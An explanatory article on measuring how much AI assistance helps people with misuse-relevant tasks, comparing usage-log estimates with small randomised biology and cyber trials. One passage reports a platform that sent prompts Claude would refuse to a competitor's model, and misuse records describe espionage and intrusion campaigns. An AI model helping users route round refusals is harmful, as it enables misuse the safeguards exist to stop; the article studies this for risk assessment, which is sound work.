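# Checking observational estimates of AI uplift against small randomised trials in misuse-relevant tasks

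## Uplift, confounding and randomisation

In AI evaluation, uplift is the change that access to an AI assistant causes in a person's performance on a task, compared with a stated alternative such as the internet alone. AI developers and governments try to measure it on misuse-relevant tasks because a model that brings a novice much closer to building a biological weapon or carrying out a serious cyberattack needs stronger safeguards than one that adds little to a search engine. Some estimates are observational, meaning that they come from records of ordinary use, in which people chose whether to use AI. Others come from uplift trials, experiments in which researchers randomly assign people or tasks to conditions with or without AI.

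Observational records can cover many thousands of people, but those who choose to use AI may differ from those who do not in ways that also affect their performance. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but they are slow and mostly small. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies, and the median study they discussed had 110 participants. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, described one biology trial that took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it ran. One alternative to a large trial is to check a large observational estimate against a small trial. How much such a check can establish is partly a statistical question.

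### The comparison and the task

An uplift figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the AI was compared with. Suppose 45% of a group complete a task with AI, 35% with a search engine and 15% with only a textbook. The uplift is 10 percentage points against the search engine and 30 against the textbook. Paskov and colleagues found that comparison groups vary widely between studies. Some allow basic internet search, while others provide human experts or different software. For misuse, the sensible comparison is with whatever a malicious person could already use. Draft guidance from the US government, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), therefore applies to "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what exists without it. The right comparison also changes over time. As AI features spread into everyday software, an internet-only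 comparison group becomes harder to arrange and less representative of what people do.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral term "treatment effect" to "uplift", which suggests improvement. The objection is fair, since AI access sometimes slows people down or misleads them, so uplift can be zero or negative. The choice between reporting a difference and a ratio also matters. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend dividing performance with AI by performance without it. A rise from 10% to 20% then gives a ratio of 2, while a rise from 60% to 70% gives about 1.17, although both are 10 points. Differences are easier to average, and the theory of checking observational estimates uses them.

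A misuse-relevant task draws on skills a person would need to cause serious harm, such as carrying out a laboratory procedure or finding a flaw in a computer system. Researchers rarely study the harmful task itself. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that realistically imitating malicious actors may be too dangerous or unethical, and describes a "safe proxy", a less dangerous version of the task that requires the same capabilities. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests that a laboratory study could use the yield of a non-toxic compound as a stand-in for that of a toxin. Researchers also cannot recruit terrorists, so they study students and professionals instead. For example, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned novices to use either AI and the internet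 or the internet alone.

Performance on a harmless proxy task does not always predict performance on the dangerous task it replaces. Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that a proxy predicts results on similar tasks before anyone extends its findings to less similar ones. Careful statistics cannot remove this problem. A well-run trial can establish how much AI helped its participants with the harmless task, but applying that result to a dangerous task still requires judgement.

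### Two outcomes, one of them unseen

Statisticians define a causal effect by comparing two potential outcomes for the same person, on the same task at the same time. Y(1) is the result she would get with AI, and Y(0) is the result she would get without it. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, someone who would succeed only with AI has Y(1) − Y(0) = 1. Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, and a second attempt would not recover the other, because by then she has had practice. The inability to observe both is usually called the fundamental problem of causal inference, and *High Precision Causal Model Evaluation with Conditional Randomization* (2023) gives it as the reason researchers so often resort to randomised trials.

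Since nobody can observe uplift for one person, research deals in averages. The average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a stated population. It can hide a good deal. An AI that adds 20 points for novices and nothing for experts has an average effect of 10 points in a population with equal numbers of each, and anyone worried about novices would want to know about the 20. Hence the conditional effect, which is the average among people who share certain recorded characteristics, such as education or years of experience. With x for those characteristics and E for an average, it is

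τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

where the upright bar means "among people with".

Records cannot supply τ(x) directly, because each person appears in them under one condition only. What an analyst can compute is the observational contrast: among people with characteristics x, the average result of those who used AI, minus the average result of those who did not. If T = 1 marks use and T = 0 marks non-use, this is

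ω(x) = E[Y | X = x, T = 1] − E[Y | X = x, T = 0]

The formulas look alike, but τ(x) compares the same people under two conditions, whereas ω(x) compares two groups of different people. The gap between them is the correction function, the amount one would have to add to the observational contrast to arrive at the true effect:

Δ(x) = τ(x) − ω(x)

This notation comes from *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan et al., 2025), which proves a theorem about what trial data can and cannot establish about Δ(x).

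### Trained and untrained users

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people attempt the same task, 500 with AI and 500 without. Trained people are keener on AI, so 400 of the 500 users have relevant training, compared with 100 of the 500 non-users. Without AI, 60% of trained people and 10% of untrained people succeed. AI raises both rates by 10 percentage points.

| | Trained | Untrained | All |
|---|---|---|---|
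| AI users | 280 of 400 succeed (70%) | 20 of 100 succeed (20%) | 300 of 500 succeed (60%) |
| Non-users | 60 of 100 succeed (60%) | 40 of 400 succeed (10%) | 100 of 500 succeed (20%) |

The true uplift is 10 points for everybody. An analyst whose records don't cover training has only the last column, with success rates of 60% and 20%, and finds an apparent uplift of 40 points. The extra 30 points arise because the share of trained people is 60 points higher among users than among non-users, and training raises unaided success by 50 points (0.6 × 50 = 30). In the notation above, ω is 40, τ is 10 and Δ is −30.

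This is confounding, a bias that arises because something unrecorded affects both who uses AI and how well they do. Collecting more of the same data does not remove it. A million records with these proportions would again give an estimate of 40 points, and the larger sample would make that estimate look more accurate than it is.

Confounding can also make uplift look smaller than it is. Suppose untrained people were more likely to use AI, so that users included 100 trained and 400 untrained people, while non-users included 400 trained and 100 untrained. Then 30% of users and 50% of non-users would succeed. AI would appear to lower the success rate by 20 percentage points, even though it still raises it by 10. For anyone assessing misuse risk, underestimating uplift is the worse mistake because it can make a model that provides uplift look harmless.

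If the records did include training, the analyst could compare trained users with trained non-users (70% against 60%) and untrained users with untrained non-users (20% against 10%), and would find a difference of 10 points both times. With training as part of x, Δ(x) is zero. But an analyst can never be sure that the list of recorded characteristics is complete. Motivation, for example, may well be missing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that people who adopt AI may be more motivated than those who do not, and classes usage logs as evidence of correlation only.

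### What random assignment changes

Now suppose researchers assign AI access to the same 1,000 people by lottery. Assignment does not depend on training, so each arm ends up with about 250 trained people and 250 untrained. In the AI arm, about 175 of the trained and 50 of the untrained succeed, which is 45% of the arm. In the other arm, the figures are 150 and 25, or 35%. The difference is 10 points, which is the true uplift, and the researchers found it without knowing that training mattered. The lottery also balances motivation, typing speed and any other factors the researchers didn't think to record.

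Fawkes and colleagues give three conditions under which the contrast between a trial's arms equals τ(x) for every x that occurs among the participants. Each participant's chance of getting AI must stay away from 0 and 1, the researchers must know that chance, and each participant's result must be the potential outcome for the arm they are in. Uplift trials can easily break the last condition. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that comparison groups might secretly use AI and that providers change models partway through a study. Even a trial that meets all three conditions measures the model and its users together. METR points out that many participants may be slow to learn how to get the best from an AI. Uplift could therefore grow with practice even if the model stayed the same.

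Random assignment removes systematic error but leaves chance error. In a trial of 100 people, 50 to an arm, the draw could easily put 28 trained people in one arm and 22 in the other, which by itself would shift the result by 6 points. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If such a trial observed a difference of 10 points, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −9 to 29. The 95% describes the method, not the single interval. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if researchers computed such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of them on average would contain the true effect. A hypothesis test starts from a hypothesis about the effect and rejects it if the data would be too unusual were it true. Researchers fix the level of the test in advance. The level, commonly 5%, is the highest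 chance of rejecting a true hypothesis that they will accept. Power is the chance of rejecting a false hypothesis, and it depends on the number of participants and on how far the hypothesis is from the truth. With 100 participants and a true uplift of 10 points, a test at the 5% level would reject an uplift of 40 points roughly 87% of the time, but an uplift of zero only about 18% of the time.

A small trial has a good chance of exposing a large error but very little chance of distinguishing a modest effect from no effect.

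### Rejecting, validating and correcting

A researcher who compares an observational estimate with a trial may want to reject, validate or correct the estimate, and each aim requires different evidence.

Rejecting an estimate requires a falsification test, which starts from the hypothesis that the estimate is right within some margin. With the estimate of 40 points and a margin of 5, the true uplift would be between 35 and 45 if the hypothesis were true. The trial's interval of −9 to 29 is entirely below that range. This one contradiction is enough to reject the estimate, even though the trial left the true uplift uncertain.

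Suppose instead that the records had given 12 points. The trial would not have rejected that figure, but this would not confirm the records, because the trial would not have rejected an uplift of zero or 25 points either. Greenland and colleagues list the belief that a non-significant result shows the hypothesis to be true among the standard misreadings of statistics. Validation needs an equivalence test, which must reject the hypothesis that the estimate is wrong by more than the margin. For an average effect, this takes a much larger trial. Fawkes and colleagues proved that no trial can validate the estimates for every kind of user at once without further assumptions about Δ(x).

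To correct an estimate, the researcher must learn the size and direction of its error, then add Δ(x) to ω(x). In the running example, adding −30 turns 40 into 10. But a trial provides information about Δ(x) only for the sorts of people who took part. If they were all students, applying the same −30 to working professionals assumes that confounding is equally strong among professionals, and the trial provides no evidence for that. This is a problem because researchers often use records to learn about people outside the trial. *Falsification of Internal and External Validity in Observational Studies* (2023), which deals with medical patients, describes observational data as appealing because they offer a way to estimate effects that trials cannot estimate reliably when they have too little statistical power or too little variety among participants.

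## What an uplift estimate from usage logs measures

The observational contrast ω(x) compares people who used AI with people who did not. An AI company's usage logs, even those covering millions of conversations, usually include only the people who did. Analysts who want to estimate uplift from these logs therefore have to get the comparison from somewhere else. They do this in four main ways, each with its own assumption about what would have happened without AI.

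### Four substitutes for the missing comparison

An analyst can compare users with non-users from another source, such as a survey or an employer's records. This comparison has the same risk of confounding as the one in the example of trained and untrained users. It assumes that, without AI, the users would have done as well as non-users with the same recorded characteristics. The analyst also has to measure the outcome the same way for both groups, which is hard if only one group's results come from chat logs.

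An analyst who has only usage logs can compare heavy users with light users, assuming that light users show how heavy users would have done with less AI. Even if that assumption holds, the comparison estimates the effect of using AI more, not of having it at all. The two effects could differ a lot if most of the benefit comes from the first few questions. Heavy users may also be doing different work. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of what an engineer's spending on AI measures, respondents described much of their use of coding agents as work outside their usual tasks, in unfamiliar code or on jobs they would otherwise have put off. If heavy users tend to have less familiar work, they could perform worse than light users even though AI helps them. Randomly assigning access doesn't solve this problem if participants still choose how much to use AI, as they did in the AI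 arm of Hong and colleagues' biology trial. Comparing heavy and light users within that arm therefore also gives an observational estimate.

A third option is to follow the same people from before they adopted AI to afterwards. Stable differences between people, such as training, then cancel out. But the analyst has to assume that nothing else important changed at the same time. People also gain experience and move to new projects, and they sometimes adopt AI because of the new project. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for changes over time in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long each code change by 41 core contributors would have taken an engineer without AI. The share of days on which a contributor produced at least 24 hours' worth of work, by these estimates, rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8%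 a year later. The starting figure is 2 days out of 101, and the share fell to about 1% for the rest of 2025 before it rose. Epoch AI says it has no comparison with engineers working unassisted, and treats its results as an upper bound on the time saved.

Epoch AI's study also relies on the fourth substitute, in which an AI model estimates from a transcript or a finished piece of work how long the work would have taken without AI. Differences between users and non-users can't bias this estimate, because it doesn't involve non-users. The analyst assumes instead that the estimate is right on average for the person who did the work, and that this person would have done the same work without AI.

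### Transcripts with guessed times

One large study of this kind is Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took 100,000 conversations from its chat service and had Claude estimate how long each task would take a competent professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it with Claude. Nobody timed the work in either case. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude reduced the time by about 80%. The savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports. The estimated time for some curriculum development fell from 4.5 hours to 11 minutes.

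Anthropic checked the estimates in two ways. Rewording the question made little difference (the correlations were between 0.89 and 0.93), but this shows only that Claude's estimates are consistent, not that they are accurate. The more useful check used 1,000 software tickets (short descriptions of programming jobs) for which developers had recorded both their own forecast and the time the job eventually took. Since some jobs take minutes and others weeks, Anthropic correlated the logarithms of the times (r_log). Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the recorded times, and the developers' had 0.67. Squaring these correlations shows that Claude's estimates account for about 21% of the variation in log time and the developers' for about 45%. The two were closer at ranking jobs from short to long, at 0.44 and 0.50. Claude saw only the title and description of each ticket,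 while the developers knew the code.

A high correlation doesn't show that the estimated savings are accurate, though. If Claude doubled every estimate of the time without AI, r_log would stay the same but the apparent savings would rise. For example, a job that takes 50 minutes without AI and 20 minutes with it has a saving of 60%, but a judge that puts the unassisted time at 100 minutes would make it 80%. Epoch AI's three models ranked code changes almost identically, but on the median change the highest of their three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Anthropic found that Claude's estimates were too high for short tickets, too low for long ones and too high overall. The ticket check also covers only the time without AI, so it provides no evidence about the estimates of how long users spent with Claude.

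Much of the time users spend checking and repairing a model's output may fall outside the conversation. If a user cuts a 90-minute job to 18 minutes but then spends 30 minutes on checks and repairs, the saving drops from 80% to 47%. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see this work. It also notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and that some found people took longer with AI. Those trials often used older models, which may explain part of the difference.

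In February 2026, METR used a similar method on a smaller and better-documented group. It collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in one month with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It calculated the time with AI from timestamps instead of guessing, adding up the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. To estimate the time without AI, METR had an AI judge read shortened transcripts and estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need for the successful part of the output. It instructed the judge to count failed work, abandoned work and agent setup as zero. Dividing the time without AI by the time with AI gave factors of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

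To validate the judge, METR compared its estimates with 34 human labels. Staff estimated the times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one of them estimated another 8 from the resulting code changes and issues. The judge was usually within a factor of two or three of the human estimate, with an r_log of 0.83, and its estimate was higher in most of the 34 cases. METR compares this correlation with Anthropic's 0.46, but Anthropic's tickets had recorded working times, whereas METR's labels are people's guesses about how long work they had done with AI would have taken them without it. A judge could agree closely with such guesses and share their errors.

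METR calls its factors a "soft upper bound" on uplift because they are likely to overstate it. People use AI for the tasks on which they expect it to help. They also specialise, so they would have done their own tasks faster than the generic experienced engineer the judge assumes. If someone gives up on a session without complaint and starts again in a new one, the judge may count the same work twice. Even a correct factor would apply only to the part of the day spent working with AI. Someone who codes with AI for four hours at a factor of 4 and spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in 8, an overall factor of 2.5. The bound is soft because the factors can also understate uplift, for instance if the same person gains even more from AI on tasks other than coding.

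A trial can measure the judge's error on one model's transcripts, but a correction based on that measurement could be wrong for the model's successor. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) examined AI judges that decide whether an agent has completed a task, and found that a fixed judge's errors changed with the version of the agent under evaluation. On software tasks, judges accepted failed work more often when it came from more capable agents. Li's judges assessed success, not time, but METR's method also requires judging success, since failed work has to count as zero.

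### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Even if the judge's guesses were all exact, the estimate would overstate the time AI saves, because AI changes which tasks people do. Of the 8 code changes that one METR employee labelled, 3.5 were work that the person would not have done without AI, and they made up about 47% of the estimated unassisted time. Those hours are counted as savings, although nobody would have spent them without AI.

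For this reason METR distinguished three kinds of uplift in May 2026. Old tasks are those a person would do on a typical day if AI were not available, and new tasks are those she does when it is. Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks. Uplift in value is the value of what she produces in a day with AI, divided by the value of what she would produce without it. Under certain conditions,

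uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR's example is an engineer with an eight-hour day who writes documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). AI halves the time it takes to write a pull request but has no effect on the time for documents.

| | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI | Number per day without AI | Number per day with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
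| Documents | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Pull requests | 1 | ½ | 4 | 8 |

The old tasks took 8 hours and would take 6 with AI, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. The new tasks take 8 hours and would have taken 12 without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%. The uplift in value is between the two, depending on how well extra pull requests make up for documents. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, the uplift in value is +41%.

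Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the inequality in *Formal Uplift*, assuming that people choose their tasks to get the most value from a fixed amount of time and that doubling every task doubles the value. In the example, the engineer could use AI to finish her old tasks in 6 hours and fill the day with more of the same mix, producing a third more of everything and so a third more value. She chose a different mix, so the new day must be worth at least a third more than the old one. Without AI, the new tasks would have taken 12 hours, so in 8 hours she could have done two-thirds of each, worth two-thirds of the new day's output. She chose the old mix instead, so the old day was worth at least two-thirds of the new one, which means the new day is worth at most 1.5 times the old.

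The range widens as AI gets better. If a pull request takes 5 hours without AI and 1 hour with it, the same value formula gives uplifts of 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. The extreme case is what Cunningham and Whitfill call a Cadillac task, which a person would never have done in the time it used to take but does a lot once AI makes it quick. One of them had built almost no personal software until AI could produce a working app in one go, because each app might have taken months and he never thought any was worth that long. For such tasks, uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any factor. The ordering depends on people choosing well. They act on the uplift they perceive, which may be wrong, and they may use AI now to learn it for later. METR notes that such effects could reverse the ordering.

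METR makes the same kind of objection to Anthropic's estimate for the whole economy. Anthropic sorted its conversations into standard categories of occupational work and applied the measured time saving to each category as a whole. But someone who asks Claude to translate a paragraph or turn source material into a memo may have picked the part of the job that Claude speeds up most. If people shift enough of their time towards such tasks, a very large measured speedup can accompany a very small gain in value.

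Logs and trials can therefore disagree without any confounding. A trial on the engineer's old tasks would find an uplift of 33%. Transcripts of her AI use would cover only the 8 pull requests, which took 4 hours with AI and would have taken 8 without it, an uplift of 100%. Both figures are correct, and they differ because they have different estimands (an estimand is the exact quantity a study is designed to estimate). The correction function Δ(x) is a meaningful measure of confounding only if τ(x) and ω(x) concern the same outcome on the same tasks. A researcher who took the 67-point gap between these two figures for Δ(x) might wrongly conclude that the logs were badly confounded.

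The trial's estimand may also be the less relevant of the two. METR's developer trial had people work on one issue at a time. Among the seven staff in the transcript study, the person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. Parallel work may account for some of that person's advantage, and a trial that doesn't allow parallel work can't measure its effect.

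The choice of unassisted worker matters even more for misuse research. Anthropic's judge estimated times for a competent professional with the necessary knowledge and tools, and METR's estimated them for an experienced engineer. Misuse trials mostly measure whether a novice can complete a task at all. If a professional needs five hours for a laboratory procedure that a novice would never manage without help, time saved relative to the professional is a poor measure of the novice's uplift, which is a change in the chance of success.

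METR suggests validating its transcript method against a randomised trial, the kind of check that Fawkes and colleagues' theorem covers. The check would be informative if the trial drew its tasks from the same pool as the transcripts and measured the same outcome. Otherwise, a rejection could reflect only the difference between the transcript tasks and the trial tasks.

### Whose work the logs record

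An estimate from logs is also an average over whoever uses that company's product. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) studies how much this matters for estimates of occupational exposure to AI, the share of an occupation's tasks in which AI can replace or assist a worker. Exposure is different from uplift, but researchers estimate it from the same kind of logs. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US employment but produce 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise ones. Food preparation workers are 8.8% of the workforce and produce 0.7% of conversations.

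Yin and Ogut estimated how employment had changed since 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI. They changed only the logs used to measure exposure, keeping the worker data and statistical method fixed. Across ten such measures, the size of the estimated employment effect varied by a factor of 1.9. Moving from the earliest to the latest consumer logs from Claude nearly doubled the estimated fall in employment, from 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points for the same increase in exposure. Replacing Anthropic's consumer logs with its enterprise logs reversed the sign, although the enterprise estimates were not statistically significant. Both sets of logs came from the same vendor and used the same method of classifying conversations, so Yin and Ogut attribute the difference to the users.

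Reweighting the measures to match each occupation's share of the workforce reduced the estimated effect by 42% for the measure based on Microsoft's Copilot, whose users are closer to the general workforce, and by 93% for one based on Claude.

The same arithmetic applies to uplift. Suppose AI saves programmers 80% of their time and everyone else 40%. If programmers are 32% of users, the average saving in the logs is about 53%. If they are 3.4% of the workforce, the average weighted by the workforce is about 41%. More conversations from the same platform would not narrow this gap. Reweighting the logs to match the workforce does, but it corrects only the mix of occupations and assumes that the users in each occupation resemble their colleagues who don't use AI. Yin and Ogut also point out that no current dataset shows how the tasks people bring to the platform differ from the rest of their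 work.

### What records of suspected misuse contain

AI companies also publish accounts of people they have caught misusing their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, extortion, influence campaigns, weapons software and biological research. Anthropic defines uplift there as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", which is a causal definition, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The case studies, however, provide investigators' judgements. They describe campaigns that would previously have required teams of skilled operators and breaches that took two or three hours, but give no figures for similar attackers without AI. In one biological case, Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited and mainly clerical. That judgement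 may well be right, but it has no comparison group or margin of error.

The closest thing to a numerical estimate of uplift is the risk score in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over one year for malicious cyber activity. Each account could receive up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and evasion of detection, up to 35 for the model's capacity to help and the user's interface, and up to 30 for observed or potential impact. Claude graded the users' technical sophistication. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

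The score can't serve as an uplift estimate. Intent, skill and damage all earn points, so an expert who would have done just as much damage without AI could still score highly. All 832 people used Claude, so the data contain no comparison group. Neither publication uses logs to estimate misuse uplift, meaning how much better people did than they would have done without the model, so neither provides a number that a falsification test could check.

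Producing an uplift estimate from usage logs would take more than adding a comparison group, because the logs are incomplete in several ways. First, they often don't show the outcome. They show it best for cyberattacks that people carry out through the AI itself. When one hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and political groups, Anthropic could tell that the intrusions reached the internal systems of at least 14. Once an influence operation goes live, Anthropic can no longer see it directly and has to rely on open-source research and data from other platforms. Physical projects are even harder to follow. One group developing a guided rocket appears to have had a failed field test, which Anthropic inferred because the group came back to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. If the test had succeeded, the group might have had no reason to come back.

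Intent is often unclear too. In biology the same request can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biological cases meant harm. When it searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science. Anthropic also observes that people who openly state a malicious purpose are often not very sophisticated, while more capable ones hide it or spread the work over many sessions. A sample of recognisable misuse will therefore tend to contain too many careless people, whose uplift may not be typical.

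Usage logs also don't record the work people do elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of actors who appeared to use several AI models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that threat activity is seldom confined to one platform. Some of the work involves no AI. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research organisation run by Russian operatives. OpenAI concluded that much of the organisation's published material was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. An analyst would overstate the uplift by crediting the whole operation to ChatGPT. Overlooking help from a second model would lead to an underestimate of the uplift from AI in general.

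Refusals create a similar difficulty. According to Anthropic, one platform for life scientists automatically sent prompts to a competitor's model when Claude would have refused them. Counting a refusal in Claude's logs as no assistance would be wrong for those users. A researcher working on avian influenza got help only from Anthropic's weakest models because safeguards blocked the work on the stronger ones. An estimate from logs like these measures uplift from whatever the safeguards let through. A trial that gave participants a stronger model without those safeguards would estimate a different quantity.

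Finally, the records leave out everyone the company did not catch. Some customers reach Claude through services that retain no data, so Anthropic cannot see the content of their conversations. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated actors may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. The published sample is narrower still. Guru and colleagues included only accounts for which they had enough detail, and Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse.

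This kind of selection can distort an estimate severely. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack with the help of an AI model and 100 succeed. The company learns of half the successes, because victims report them, but only 5% of the failures. Its files hold 50 successes and 45 failures, a success rate of 53% when the true rate is 10%. If the company mostly caught clumsy users, who fail more often, the estimate would be too low. Yin and Ogut could reweight their data because official statistics give each occupation's share of the workforce, but no comparable statistics exist for attackers.

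## What small uplift trials in biology and cybersecurity have measured

An uplift trial compares people working with and without AI, a comparison that records of attackers lack, but its participants are volunteers doing harmless exercises. The independent trials so far have mostly tested models from 2025. Their results range from no detectable benefit to accuracy more than three times as high with AI as without it.

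### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices access to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The trial cost $1.9 million. About four in five participants were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned, so the arms differed only in access to AI. The AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. At the start, these models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Participants in this arm could also use GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out during the trial.

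Participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that covered skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which arm each sample came from. The primary outcome, chosen in advance, was success at all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus).

Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate. The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

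The same data look more informative as a difference. The gap is −1.4 percentage points, with a standard 95% interval from about −10 to 7, so the trial provides good evidence that AI did not add 20 points. A ratio can't be precise when hardly anyone succeeds, because it divides one small and uncertain number by another.

Hong and colleagues had planned to detect an effect of about that size. They assumed that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given the trial 90% power. The tasks turned out to be much harder than they had assumed. At the 6.6% success rate observed without AI, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's.) These odds ratios correspond to a rise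 in the success rate to about 12% and 17% respectively, so the trial would have missed a near-doubling about two times in three.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, breaks down the results by task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
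| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The closest was in cell culture, where a gap at least as large in AI's favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture gap was wider (80% with AI against 63% without) and significant. This result deserves less weight because people decided whether to keep attending after they were randomly assigned, and having AI may have affected that decision. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. With four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%.

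AI seems to have helped people get started. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm completed the step. These results are not independent, because a few people who get ahead early raise the count at every later step. In a statistical model that used only the furthest step each person reached, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

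Because so few people had finished, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a "typical" task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the model's assumptions.) For the primary outcome, success at all three core tasks, the model's estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is better treated as exploratory. It also assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are similar enough for one task to inform the estimate for another. Participants' conversations give some reason to doubt this, because the AI models provided usable instructions for cell culture but often made mistakes on the DNA sequences and materials for cloning.

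### Who gained, and who used AI most

This average could hide large gains for some people. Hong and colleagues checked for such differences in cell culture, the only later task with enough successes, and found no sign that uplift depended on nonverbal reasoning, biology experience or earlier experience with AI. However, the trial could have detected only very large differences. If participants were split into two equal groups, uplift would have to differ between the groups by about 30 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. The lack of subgroup differences is therefore weak evidence that the conditional effect τ(x) is the same for everyone.

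The trial also allows an observational comparison between heavier and lighter users within the AI arm, whose total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Heavier use did not significantly predict success in cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73), and neither did uploading more images (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52). Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship between more AI use and more success.

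That conclusion is too strong for the data, because the interval includes odds of success nearly three times as high for heavier users. The comparison also reintroduces the confounding that random assignment had removed. People who are stuck may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit, while the most motivated may ask more and work harder, which would exaggerate it.

This observational figure estimates the effect of using AI more, while the randomised figure for the same task estimates the effect of having access to it, so agreement between them would not validate the observational figure even if both estimates were precise. The success counts imply an odds ratio of about 1.8 for access, with an interval from roughly 0.9 to 3.5, which overlaps almost entirely with the interval for heavier use.

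### Biology on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied written and coding tasks, with models from the same period, and found much more uplift. The study was a collaboration between the AI data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university researchers. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems with either the internet alone or a choice of models that included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.

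In the study, accuracy was about 5% for novices without AI and just over 17% for novices with it, a gain of 12 percentage points and about a 3.4-fold increase. The study's headline claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is based on an odds ratio. On a test of practical virology problems, novices averaged 28% with AI and 5% without. On a test about human pathogens, they averaged 41% with AI and 10% without. Experts working without AI had averaged 22% on the virology test and 31% on the pathogen test.

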